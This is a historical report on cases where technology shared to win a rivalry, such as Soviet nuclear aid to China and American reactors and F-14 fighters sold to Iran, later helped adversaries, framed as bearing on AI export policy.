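# When technology shared to win a rivalry later helped adversaries: the historical record and its bearing on AI exports

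## What counts as technology transfer that backfired

States have often sold, given away or published advanced technology to gain ground on a rival, and some of that technology later strengthened an adversary. In the 1970s, for example, the United States sold the Shah of Iran billions of dollars' worth of fighter jets, missiles and other weapons, hoping that a well-armed Iran would stabilize the Middle East (Cato Institute, *Risky Business*, 2018). After a revolution drove out the Shah in 1979, a new government hostile to Washington took over the arsenal and used it in a war against Iraq.

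A technology transfer is the movement of equipment, materials, designs, software or skill from a state or firm, the supplier, to a recipient. Blowback is harm to the supplier, or a gain for its adversary, caused by technology the supplier chose to share. Writers on the arms trade often use the word more narrowly. The Cato Institute uses it to mean that a former ally becomes an adversary and uses the weapons against the United States. Read literally, this excludes Iran's war with Iraq, although Iran is the institute's first example. *Power, Profit, or Prudence* (Thrall, Cohen and Dorminey, 2020) distinguishes blowback, a direct harm to the United States, from dispersion, in which weapons sold to a foreign government end up with criminals or adversaries. The wider definition used here covers both, because a supplier deciding whether to share has reason to worry about both.

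The word "blowback" comes from firearms, where it means the gas that escapes to the rear when a weapon fires. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) adopted it as a metaphor, and the earliest known use also concerns Iran. In *Blowback*, an essay in The Nation (2001), Chalmers Johnson, a scholar of Asia and former CIA consultant, traced that use to a CIA report of March 1954. The report covered the coup that had removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, the year before and put the Shah firmly in power. The Intercept quotes the passage, in which the agency told officers on such operations to keep "possibilities of blowback against the United States" always in mind. The CIA fought in court to keep the report secret and released only one sentence, according to the National Security Archive (2000), a research group that publishes government records. A former official gave the report to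 The New York Times, which published it in 2000.

Johnson defined blowback as the unintended consequences of policies that the government had kept secret from the American people. This report does not require secrecy for technology transfers. Some were covert, but suppliers also sold technology under public contracts or published designs, and the resulting harm did not depend on whether voters knew.

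### Three tests for a case

Adversaries acquire technology in many ways, but a case counts as blowback from sharing only if it meets three conditions. The supplier must have chosen to share the technology, or knowingly allowed someone else to. Rivalry must have been a main reason for doing so. And an adversary must have gained something it would otherwise have lacked or got later.

The test of choice excludes espionage. Soviet spies stole American atomic bomb secrets in the 1940s, but the US government had not decided to share them, so the episode has much more bearing on how to guard secrets than on when to share them. Theft from a recipient does count. If insurgents seize tanks from an army that the supplier equipped, the supplier's own decision put the tanks within their reach. Copying also counts, as when a buyer takes apart a purchased engine and reproduces it. These cases qualify even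 if the supplier did not foresee the outcome, as long as it made the transfer knowingly or a government that could have stopped the transfer allowed it.

For exports, the evidence that a transfer was a choice is often a licence, which is a government's permission for a particular export. Only a relatively small share of American exports require one, according to *Do I need an export license to ship my product*, a US government guide from 2009. Whether an exporter must apply depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, so even an ordinary commercial item can require a licence if the buyer or the purpose is worrying. A Commerce Department licence usually covers one transaction. It lists the approved goods, the end user and any intermediaries, the destination, the quantity and value, and how long the permission lasts, according to the National Law Review.

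The Commerce Department handles most dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, while the State Department licenses munitions. The line between the two categories is not firm. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of imaging satellites, which serve civilian and commercial customers, help governments verify arms control agreements, and also make weapons more accurate. Some security specialists would call anything with a possible future military application dual-use, while many scientists and entrepreneurs who have only civilian applications in mind reject such hypothetical concerns. So much technology could qualify that officials learn little from the label alone, and the amount of further work needed to turn a civilian product into a military one matters more.

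Major weapons go through a longer procedure. The buyer sends a request to the Pentagon or the State Department, officials who specialise in that country prepare a risk assessment, and Congress has 15 to 30 days to object. A completed approval is good evidence that a government chose to share, but weaker evidence that anyone weighed the danger. Thrall and colleagues found that strategic and economic factors influenced American arms sales after 2001, but found no evidence that risk did, even though a 1976 law requires the assessment.

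Rivalry is harder to document, because most transfers have several motives. An arms seller may want to shift a regional balance of power or gain leverage over the buyer, but also to create jobs, make profits and lower the price per aircraft for its own air force. Donald Trump defended a large sale to Saudi Arabia by saying it would create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Cold War cases are usually clearer, because from 1950 to 1991 the United States sold arms only to allies and other states it thought useful against the Soviet Union. Gallagher and colleagues describe states using transfers of technology in general the same way, to build up the military and economic power of friendly countries relative to potential adversaries.

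One way to apply the test is to ask whether the supplier would have made the transfer on the same terms without a rival. A firm's sale of machine tools to anyone who pays does not qualify merely because it happens during a cold war, but the same sale would qualify if a government approved it to draw the buyer away from its rival. The adversary that later profits from a transfer may also be a different country from the rival that prompted it. Washington supplied missiles for use against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and some went to Iran and North Korea.

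### Why the adversary's gain is hard to establish

The test of gain is the hardest to apply because it requires estimating what the adversary would have had if the supplier had refused to share the technology. It is easy to see that the supplier shared it and that the adversary has it, but those facts alone don't show that the sharing mattered.

Suppose a state buys a specialised machine in 1980 and has the weapon it wants by 1986. If another country would have sold it an equally good machine in 1982, and the remaining work would have taken just as long, the first supplier's sale saved the state two years. If nobody else made such machines and the state could not build one itself, the sale may have made the weapon possible, though the shipping records would look the same as in the first case.

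Much therefore depends on foreign availability, the degree to which a recipient could get an equivalent elsewhere or make it. American export law uses a formal version of this idea that covers only other suppliers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign availability described*, a product counts as available abroad when a country can in fact obtain it from a non-US source, at comparable quality, and in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. Neither a single working prototype in a foreign laboratory nor a mass-produced but inferior model meets all of these conditions.

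Exporters have an interest in believing that buyers have other options, and the claim is common enough that the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* takes its title from it. The claim is sometimes true. The arms-trade analyst William Hartung argued in 1990 that a potential US adversary was as likely to receive weapons from US allies such as Italy or France as from anyone else. But the Stimson Center points out that only a handful of states can meet their own defence needs, so most countries must buy from somebody. A joint refusal by all the capable suppliers could therefore affect those countries far more than a refusal by one, which may change little.

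More advanced states can develop a technology themselves. Independent invention is not blowback, even when it produces a technology that a supplier had earlier shared, because the sharing did not cause it. In practice the two are hard to distinguish. According to Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), governments cut off by suppliers fund research at home, find partners outside the group of states that imposed the controls, or buy through intermediaries and shell companies. How well the domestic research goes depends on how complex the technology is, what expertise is available and how soon the state needs a result.

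Gallagher and colleagues reviewed American controls during and after the Cold War. For nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology, they concluded that denial had slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and had also spurred them to develop their own technology. If that is right, an adversary usually gains time from a transfer, which can be very valuable to a state that goes to war in the interval. The finding also makes it harder to judge what would have happened without the transfer, because refusal changes what the adversary does. A government that can buy a machine may never fund the programme to build one, so an analyst cannot assume that a domestic programme would have run at the same pace without the imports.

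Having a technology is also a poor measure of being able to use it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and contact with experts, and that documents do not fully convey. An engineer who has run a plant for years can often tell which fault to look for first, but could not write down everything behind that judgement. Gallagher and colleagues list tacit knowledge and costly facilities among the barriers that slow a country's own development, even when materials are easy to get. A stolen or resold blueprint may therefore help an adversary less than it appears to. Training may help more, and it leaves fewer traces in customs records than a shipment of parts.

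### Routes of return

Shared technology can harm its supplier in several ways, and one case can involve more than one of them. The most obvious is that the recipient changes sides, as Iran did in 1979. The Cato Institute also includes recipients that were never allies but that nobody saw as future opponents at the time of sale. Somalia, for example, bought American tanks and surface-to-air missiles in the 1980s, and American troops intervened there in 1992.

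Civilian goods can also be turned to military use without any change of government or alliance. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States. Goswami notes that both suppliers had meant these for peaceful purposes. The case is at the edge of the definition because India was an enemy of neither country. The test set back the suppliers' effort to contain nuclear weapons, but no power hostile to them gained directly.

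Sometimes a third party obtains the technology, by purchase, gift, corruption or force. The United States gave Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan fighters, who later sold some of them. Even a loyal recipient may fail to keep the technology secure. Islamic State, the jihadist group, captured enough American equipment from the Iraqi army in 2014 to supply three divisions.

Technology transfer can also backfire in a less familiar way, when a supplier deliberately exports a weakened version that it can defeat or read if necessary, and someone else finds the flaw. The supplier's own citizens may rely on equipment with the same flaw. The encryption that American firms sold abroad in the 1990s carried this risk because export rules held it below full strength.

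Sometimes the rival is the customer, as when Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, so nobody has to defect or divert anything. The supplier expects the money, the influence or the buyer's continued dependence to be worth more than what the rival learns from the goods, but it may be wrong.

The routes differ in what a supplier could have done about them. Inspections after delivery may reveal that a civilian reactor is making plutonium for a bomb, or that missiles are missing from storage. Inspection protects the supplier much less if the government that agreed to it falls, and not at all if the supplier knowingly sold to its rival and misjudged the consequences.

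### The cases people remember

Writing on this subject often returns to Iran, Iraq and Afghanistan because the transfers there went wrong. Historians have little to say about weapons that sat in a friendly country's depots for thirty years or deterred an attack. The famous cases help explain how technology comes back to harm its supplier, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. By the Cato Institute's count, the United States delivered arms to 167 countries between 2002 and 2016, while the institute's examples of blowback, which go back to the 1970s, come from fewer than ten.

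The Cato Institute also observes that in nearly every conflict the United States has entered since the Cold War, its forces and their allies have faced American-made weapons. This observation leaves out the transfers that led to no war, so it is not a failure rate, and a country that has armed most of the world will meet its own weapons almost anywhere it fights. It also doesn't show that those opponents gained much, since many of them could have bought comparable small arms from other makers. The institute, which opposes most of these sales, acknowledges that no hard data exist on the precise relationship between many of the usual warning signs and the probability of a bad outcome.

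A transfer that meets all three tests may still have been worth making. The same critics think the United States was sensible to supply its NATO allies with advanced weapons during the Cold War, because the weapons strengthened deterrence in Europe. If the Soviet Union had obtained some of them, the United States would have had to weigh the Soviet gain against that added deterrence.

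## Why rivalry makes suppliers share more

After 1945, the United States tried to keep nuclear technology secret so that it would not reach adversaries. Within ten years it began to share the technology, and the Soviet Union soon did the same, in large part because the two were competing.

### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted nuclear cooperation even with Britain and Canada, America's partners in building the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union also discouraged nuclear work in its Eastern European satellites. But the superpowers could not keep the technology to themselves. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build reactors, and the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe found in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that they were mostly willing to sell them.

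Secrecy was also eroding goodwill toward the United States. *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Jonas, 1958), a study for the US Air Force, described allies' resentment of the American restrictions. It also described how Soviet propaganda had claimed ever since Hiroshima that the Soviet Union was developing the atom for peace while the West built bigger bombs.

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a new approach, Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the United Nations. The main nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. When the Soviet Union stalled, the United States went ahead alone. Congress loosened the law in 1954, and the government began signing agreements with individual countries. Each partner received the technical information to build a research reactor, a small reactor for experiments and making isotopes,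 and could lease the fuel.

The CIA's *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation* (1954) judged that Moscow was unlikely to respond to the program by offering reactors to underdeveloped countries, and would at most advertise reactors in its satellites or in China. In January 1955 the Soviet Union offered nuclear help to China and four Eastern European countries. It then went further than the CIA had expected, with offers to Egypt, Yugoslavia and India.

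In February 1955, Eisenhower and his advisers argued at a National Security Council meeting about building nuclear power plants in other countries. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, worried about cost and security and wanted to delay. Robert Cutler, the national security adviser, pointed out that most of the plants would need an American subsidy. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the United States had been promising this benefit to the world for over a year, and would be in a very serious position if the offer proved "a dud and a bluff". He dreaded the results if the Soviets got ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, thought it would be a terrible mistake even to let them catch up. Eisenhower agreed with Dulles and Lodge. He told Wilson that atomic submarines were also uneconomical but still of vast importance.

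After its first public offer of nuclear help, Washington found it harder to refuse more. It had made the offer partly to improve its reputation, which would suffer if it failed to deliver while Moscow was making its own offers. In June 1955 Eisenhower said the United States would help "free nations" pay for research reactors, according to *Atomic Plan of Eisenhower*, a newspaper report of the time. A partner could apply for up to $350,000, or about half the cost. Jonas counted 49 American agreements in force by the end of 1957.

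### Shaming, outbidding and cooperation

*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) explains decisions to share nuclear technology by each superpower's relations with the weaker states in its bloc. Each superpower wanted to keep its followers loyal and attract new ones, so it had to respond to what the other said and offered. The paper identifies three mechanisms: competitive shaming, outbidding, and cooperation between the rival blocs.

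In competitive shaming, one power publicly criticises its rival, and the rival changes its behaviour to avoid losing support. Colgan and Miller argue that Soviet criticism pushed the United States into Atoms for Peace. Consistent with this, Lodge told the council that Eisenhower's speech had transformed attitudes toward the United States at the United Nations. The CIA analysts also expected most of the benefit to be goodwill, and warned against demanding political commitments in return. American officials clearly cared about their country's reputation, but it is less certain how much of the damage to it came from Soviet criticism, because allies had their own reasons to dislike a law that shut them out.

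Colgan and Miller see the Soviet sharing programme as an attempt to outbid the American one by offering followers more. Jonas, writing at the time, called American sharing the most important of several pressures on Moscow. The satellites also wanted some return for the uranium and scientists they had supplied to the Soviet nuclear programme, and Czech scientists had begun building a reactor on their own. Soviet physicists wanted contact with colleagues abroad. The Soviet military programme had also grown large enough for Moscow to spare some material and staff.

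The Soviet Union announced aid similar to America's, but its terms were less generous. Even satellite states that had supplied raw materials for years had to pay for their research reactors, and most projects ran behind schedule.

The third mechanism produced the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the superpowers helped found in 1957 to run nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting intended to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Colgan and Miller argue that both governments wanted to limit the danger that sharing posed to their dominance. Jonas saw signs of this in how Moscow kept its satellites' nuclear work at a level it could control. But cooperation was limited at first. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies refused to open their facilities to inspectors, and Moscow supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards.

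All of this evidence comes from one case. In the abstract of *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller say they aim to probe the plausibility of their argument, and they call conventional accounts incomplete. They give good reasons to think rivalry contributed to the change, but one case cannot show how much sharing would have happened without rivalry.

### How competition helps the buyer

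Gheorghe focuses on what a buyer could do once several countries were willing to sell. She traced who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2014. The enrichment and reprocessing plants matter most for weapons, because enrichment can concentrate uranium until it is usable in a bomb and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

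In her account, suppliers compete mainly for market share, so one seller's contract is another's loss. A seller that fears losing the contract may cut its price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. It may offer a larger reactor, which produces more spent fuel and therefore more plutonium. It may also ask fewer questions about how the buyer will use the technology. Few suppliers may have what the buyer wants, but the buyer can benefit even when it negotiates with only one, as long as that seller knows that others are ready to bid.

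India was especially good at using the rivalry to get better terms. Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later volunteered details of what the Soviets could provide. According to Jonas, India's talks with Moscow deadlocked over the terms. The prospect of a Soviet deal was still useful. Gheorghe found that India got better finance, technology and conditions from Washington than it would have got from Moscow.

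India also played NATO members against one another. A British official feared "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain supplied the designs for India's first research reactor on terms that gave India more control than France had offered. These allies were competing commercially, and neither Britain nor France had to worry about the other's weapons.

In Gheorghe's theory, hostility between the superpowers matters instead because only great powers can make suppliers follow common rules, and they struggle to do so while trying to undermine each other. When relations improved in the 1970s, Washington and Moscow organised the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed in 1976 to hold back from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them.

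South Korea sought nuclear technology before and after this change. In the 1960s Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and the United States all offered it nuclear power plants. When it sought a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, Washington persuaded France to withdraw the offer, in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

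Gheorghe also points out that seven of the ten states that built nuclear weapons did so by 1974, two more between 1975 and 1990, and only one afterwards. These totals are weaker evidence than the South Korean negotiations, because competition among sellers cannot explain all of the early cases. The United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb by 1949, before there was much of a market for nuclear technology, and Britain tested one in 1952.

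### Which countries suppliers choose to help

If rivalry influences sharing, suppliers should favour countries that are useful against their opponents. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, tested this statistically, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that suppliers favoured allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favoured other democracies. He found very little support for a competing explanation based on norms and nonproliferation.

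The result for countries that share an enemy with the supplier is the best evidence on rivalry, because the shared enemy is the reason to help. Allies and fellow democracies are also natural trading partners, so a supplier might choose them without thinking about a rival. Signing an agreement also doesn't guarantee delivery. India signed one with the United States in 1955 but still had to negotiate for the technology itself.

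Suppliers have more to lose from sensitive nuclear assistance, which means helping to design or build a bomb, supplying weapons-grade material, or helping to build plants that make it. Kroenig analysed a data set of such transfers in *Exporting the Bomb* (2009). The data covered 1951 to 2000, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008). He concluded that the supplier's strategic position mattered most and found no support for economic motives.

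In a talk that the Cato Institute published as *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig argues that when a weaker country gets the bomb, a powerful one can no longer invade it or credibly threaten to. He therefore expects a state to be less likely to give nuclear help to a country it could invade, and more likely to help one with which it shares an enemy. He also expects states that depend on a superpower for protection to hold back, because superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons almost everywhere and pressure suppliers.

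France met all three conditions when it helped Israel from 1959 to 1965. It could not have invaded Israel, and both countries opposed Egypt, which was supporting the rebellion against French rule in Algeria. France could also ignore American objections, whereas Argentina could not, and in 1985 dropped a plan to provide Libya with reprocessing facilities after the United States objected. The Soviet Union fits the theory less easily, because it helped China's weapons programme even though it could have sent an army there. Kroenig argues that Moscow saw the United States as the greater enemy, and it later changed its mind about China.

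Rivalry does not lead suppliers to share everything. A superpower may gain influence by giving other countries research reactors but lose some of its freedom to act militarily if a recipient builds a bomb. This helps explain why the United States subsidised reactors for its friends in the 1950s but fought to stop an ally from buying a reprocessing plant in the 1970s.

### Profit, prestige and aid

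Profit does not explain the American decisions of 1955 well, since Wilson and Cutler objected to the cost and Eisenhower wanted to go ahead anyway. It explains other cases better. George Michael, who reviewed Kroenig's book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, thought Kroenig had neglected money, which he considered the main reason for North Korea's nuclear help to Syria and for much of Russia's to Iran. Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that economic competition influenced suppliers' bids for civilian projects at least as much as strategic goals did, and identified several deals with little or no strategic motive. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) points to commercial interests and prestige in French, Canadian and West German transfers to Asia in the 1970s, motives that conflicted with American pressure.

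These findings conflict with Kroenig's statistics less than they seem to. If nearly every supplier wants money, that desire won't explain why some sell and others refuse, even if none would have sold for nothing. Sensitive transfers are also rare, so a few cases with disputed motives could change the overall results.

Prestige is hard to separate from rivalry because countries gain it by comparison with others. The Soviet Union used its first nuclear power station, a small pilot plant that opened in 1954, to claim world leadership in the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It might have done this without an American programme to compete with, but it would have had less reason to supply reactors to other countries.

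Suppliers shared nuclear technology partly as development aid. Eisenhower thought nuclear power might be economical in the Andes, and Canada counted its reactor sale to India as aid. But an aid programme would have had no obvious reason to limit its grants to "free nations". Cutler also told the council that it was "a cruel deception" to promise cheap nuclear power to countries that lacked the technology to use it.

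Gheorghe explains Atoms for Peace differently. Other countries were already selling nuclear technology, so in her view Washington and Moscow entered the market to influence what buyers received and to slow the spread of weapons. The objectives that American officials adopted in 1955 included both forestalling Soviet exploitation of the peaceful atom and preventing diversion to weapons. But in the February debate on nuclear power, the president's advisers talked about the Soviet Union getting ahead, and nobody raised the danger that recipients might build bombs.

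Rivalry would be a less likely cause if either superpower had firm plans to supply reactors before the other criticised it or made an offer, if friendly and unfriendly countries got equal terms, or if sharing continued at the same pace after the rivalry ended. The timing fits rivalry better for the Soviet Union, which made its offer a year after Eisenhower's speech, than for the United States, which was also responding to sales by its own allies. The American grants clearly favoured one side.

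The period after the Cold War is harder to interpret. Gheorghe found few new transfers of nuclear facilities after 1991. The end of the rivalry may explain this, but export rules had also become stricter, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had reduced demand for reactors. Russia and the United States still dominated international nuclear cooperation between 2000 and 2015, so other motives were enough to sustain much of the trade.

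## Recipients that changed sides: China and Iran

The Soviet Union helped China build a nuclear industry in the 1950s, and in 1969 the two countries fought on their common border. The United States gave Iran a research reactor and sold it the F-14, then the most advanced American fighter, but lost Iran as an ally in 1979. The United States also sold arms to China in the 1980s, suspending the sales in 1989. Each supplier wanted a stronger partner against the other superpower, and each partner later became an opponent. How much a recipient could still do with the technology after the break depended largely on how much it needed the supplier's continuing help.

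### Soviet nuclear aid to China

In April 1954 the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear project, Igor Kurchatov, and the minister for the nuclear industry wrote to the Soviet leadership about American nuclear cooperation with Western Europe. They expected Washington to use the work of European scientists for military purposes, and proposed responding by building up nuclear research in friendly countries, beginning with China. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, describes this letter and a second one, which extended the proposal to Poland and Czechoslovakia and noted that all three countries had uranium.

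Rivalry with the United States gave the Soviet Union a reason to share reactors with China, but in 1954 it was also a reason to withhold nuclear weapons. When China's leader, Mao Zedong, asked for help with a bomb that October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused and offered the protection of Soviet weapons instead. Roland Timerbaev, a retired Russian diplomat, recounts the conversation in PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №8* (1998). By the Soviet ambassador's account, Khrushchev argued that if Moscow gave China the bomb, Washington would give one to West Germany.

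Khrushchev changed his mind about helping China build a bomb in 1957. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history based on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews, attribute this mainly to his political troubles. Senior colleagues tried to remove him that June, Mao quickly supported him, and Khrushchev helped China in return. Cui and Wang (2025), in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs*, think he also wanted China to rely on Soviet help so that Moscow could influence its armed forces and control the pace of its bomb programme. They acknowledge that the documents that might settle the question are still closed. The 1957 decision is therefore a less clear case of sharing technology to win a rivalry than the reactor offer was, though keeping China loyal was itself part of the contest with the United States.

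On 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete atomic industry, including bomb production. It promised to sell China equipment for enriching uranium, supply sample missiles and help design a test site, and to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. In 1958 a Soviet-designed research reactor started up near Beijing, and Moscow sent 111 nuclear specialists and 43 geologists. Designers from Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, spent part of that summer explaining how to assemble and detonate a bomb. More than 10,000 Soviet experts of all kinds worked in China in the 1950s and 1960s, according to a Soviet official cited by Timerbaev. About 11,000 Chinese engineers, technicians and skilled workers and 1,000 scientists trained in the Soviet Union.

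Moscow tried to keep China some distance behind it in weapons technology. Shen and Xia found that each Soviet weapons expert could lecture only on the part of a 1951 bomb design he had been responsible for. The commander of the Soviet rocket forces told a general who was training Chinese missile crews that he should discuss only equipment already delivered. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy their outdated weapons.

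The alliance began to fail in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would draw the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. The two governments also quarrelled over a Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile that landed in China unexploded after a Taiwanese aircraft fired it. Soviet engineers wanted to study it, but the Chinese put them off for months and then delivered it without its guidance sensor.

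By then Soviet workers had loaded the model bomb into sealed railway cars, where it stood under guard for about half a year. In June 1959 the Soviet Communist Party told Beijing that it was suspending delivery, saying that a leak could wreck the talks with Washington and London on banning nuclear tests. It added that China would need at least two years to produce material for a bomb anyway. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

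When they left, nine of the 30 nuclear projects that Moscow had promised to help build were complete, and nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. But according to a Chinese official history that Ichikawa quotes, the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was basically complete, while builders had only just laid the foundations of the plutonium reactor. This may help explain why China made its first bomb from enriched uranium. The country mobilised 26 ministries and 900 factories and research centres, and tested the bomb on 16 October 1964.

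Historians disagree widely about how much time Soviet help saved China. Some Russian experts cited by PIR Center estimate at least 10 to 15 years. Other scholars, summarised by Cui and Wang, believe China could have built its first bomb alone in 1964 or 1965, which would mean the aid saved a year at most. Shen and Xia give no figure, but conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that no other country would have provided such help.

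Russian writers have an interest in stressing Soviet generosity and Chinese official historians in stressing self-reliance, so what China's leaders expected at the time is more informative. In July 1959, just after the Soviet refusal, they planned to develop a bomb in eight years, by 1967. They already had a working reactor, a large trained staff and an enrichment plant under construction, and without these they would presumably have allowed longer. They beat the plan by three years, so it was a poor forecast, but it still makes a test in 1964 without any Soviet help seem unlikely. The estimate of 10 to 15 years comes with no reasoning that anyone could check, and a saving of several years fits the evidence best.

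In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and dozens died. Soviet officials later hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, some of which Soviet engineers had helped to design. Cui and Wang argue that the Chinese bomb was an important consideration for Moscow when it made nuclear threats in the late 1960s. The Soviet arsenal was still far larger, but the Soviet Union had helped a neighbour acquire the means to deter it, which is the danger Kroenig described.

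### American reactors and fighters in Iran

The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1957 as part of Atoms for Peace. It later supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, its enriched uranium fuel, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material and can be used to separate plutonium. In the 1970s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained Iranian nuclear engineers. Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that Washington wanted to strengthen its military alliance with Tehran and to influence Iranian policy on oil prices. Only the alliance motive had much to do with the Soviet Union.

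The fighter sale was more directly connected to the rivalry. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Iran needed an aircraft that could stop Soviet MiG-25s from flying through its airspace, and the F-14 could do so. President Richard Nixon visited Tehran in May 1972, and the Shah persuaded him to sell it. No other foreign country ever operated the F-14. Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) reports that Iran received 79, along with ten years of spare parts, long-range Phoenix missiles and pilot training. At first the sale worked as intended. Iran demonstrated the missile, and the Soviet overflights stopped.

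The government that took power in 1979 saw so little use for the F-14s that it discussed selling them back to the United States. That November, Iranian students seized the American embassy and took hostages. President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. Iran needed the aircraft after Iraq invaded in September 1980.

The Space Review reports that the CIA estimated only 40 percent of Iran's F-14s were ready for operations that September. By 1984 Iran had lost six of its 76 in combat, and the agency considered only 10 to 15 of the other 70 operational. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, puts the number at 20 to 30 during the war. Even by his count, most of the fleet was grounded, and mechanics stripped many of the grounded aircraft for parts to keep the rest flying. Iran also fired nearly all its Phoenix missiles.

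Readiness also suffered because the American technicians had left and the new government, which distrusted the air force, had purged some of its pilots. These problems probably explain more of the low readiness in 1980, when Iran still had a large stock of parts, than of the decline by 1984, when it had used up much of that stock.

The few aircraft that flew were still valuable. Some estimates credit Iranian F-14s with shooting down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft, though nobody can confirm the number because Iranians repeatedly tampered with the air force's records during and after the war. Iran kept the fleet flying by buying parts through brokers and front companies. In 1985, American investigators arrested eight people over allegations that parts had been stolen from an aircraft carrier and sent to Iran. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* reports that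 for a time dealers could buy surplus parts from the US government and resell them to Iran.

Smuggling slowed the fleet's decline but did not stop it. Sixty-eight F-14s survived the war with Iraq, and Iran was operating about 24 in 2019, according to The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019). The military aviation analyst Tom Cooper believes only about ten could fly when war broke out in 2026. That March, Israel announced it had destroyed several on the ground, though Cooper thinks some of the targets were wooden decoys.

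The American sale of F-14s gave Iran a fighter that it could not have built in the 1970s and that no other supplier could match. But Iraq suffered most of the harm. The United States spent decades chasing smugglers, and newer aircraft outclassed the F-14s by the time American or Israeli pilots might have had to fight them.

American nuclear help had a longer and less visible effect. From 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly experimented with separating plutonium, using material irradiated in the American-supplied Tehran reactor. Fuhrmann counts this among the ways civilian aid indirectly contributed to a weapons programme. The reactor also gave Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium further. When Iran began enriching to nearly 20 percent in 2010, well above the level that ordinary power reactors use, it said the reactor needed the fuel.

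However, the programme that most alarmed other governments used centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran had obtained the designs through a Pakistani network, long after the Americans had left. By June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that month, after which inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was, and Iran was at war again in 2026.

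The United States had given Iran trained engineers, a place to experiment and a civilian justification for enrichment. These helped, but Iran would probably have obtained centrifuges and enriched uranium without them.

### American arms for China in the 1980s

While Iranian mechanics were stripping F-14s for parts, the United States was starting to arm China, which had been hostile to the Soviet Union for two decades. Li finds that American governments limited military cooperation with China in the 1970s because they feared damaging their improving relations with the Soviet Union. Those relations had soured by the time Ronald Reagan became president. His administration relaxed controls on dual-use exports to China in 1983 and allowed China to buy American military equipment in 1984.

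China was interested in anti-tank and air defence systems, electronics for its fighters, and techniques for making artillery ammunition, according to an American military history published by the Nautilus Institute. The first deal between the two governments provided $98 million worth of technology and equipment to modernise ammunition plants. In the second, the Pentagon proposed to sell 55 sets of radar, navigation and other electronics for the F-8 fighter, with training and installation, for about $550 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agrees to Sell China Electronics to Update Jets*. The programme, called Peace Pearl, would have allowed the F-8 to operate in all weathers. The aircraft's existing radar had a search range of only 25 miles, according to the National Interest's *Why America Upgraded Chinese Fighter Jets With F-16 Parts*.

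The Heritage Foundation's *The Dilemma of U.S. Arms Sales to Beijing* recommended postponing a proposed naval package of torpedoes, anti-missile guns, sonars and gas turbine engines until the administration and Congress had paid more attention to its implications. China did obtain a few of the engines and used them in a new class of destroyer.

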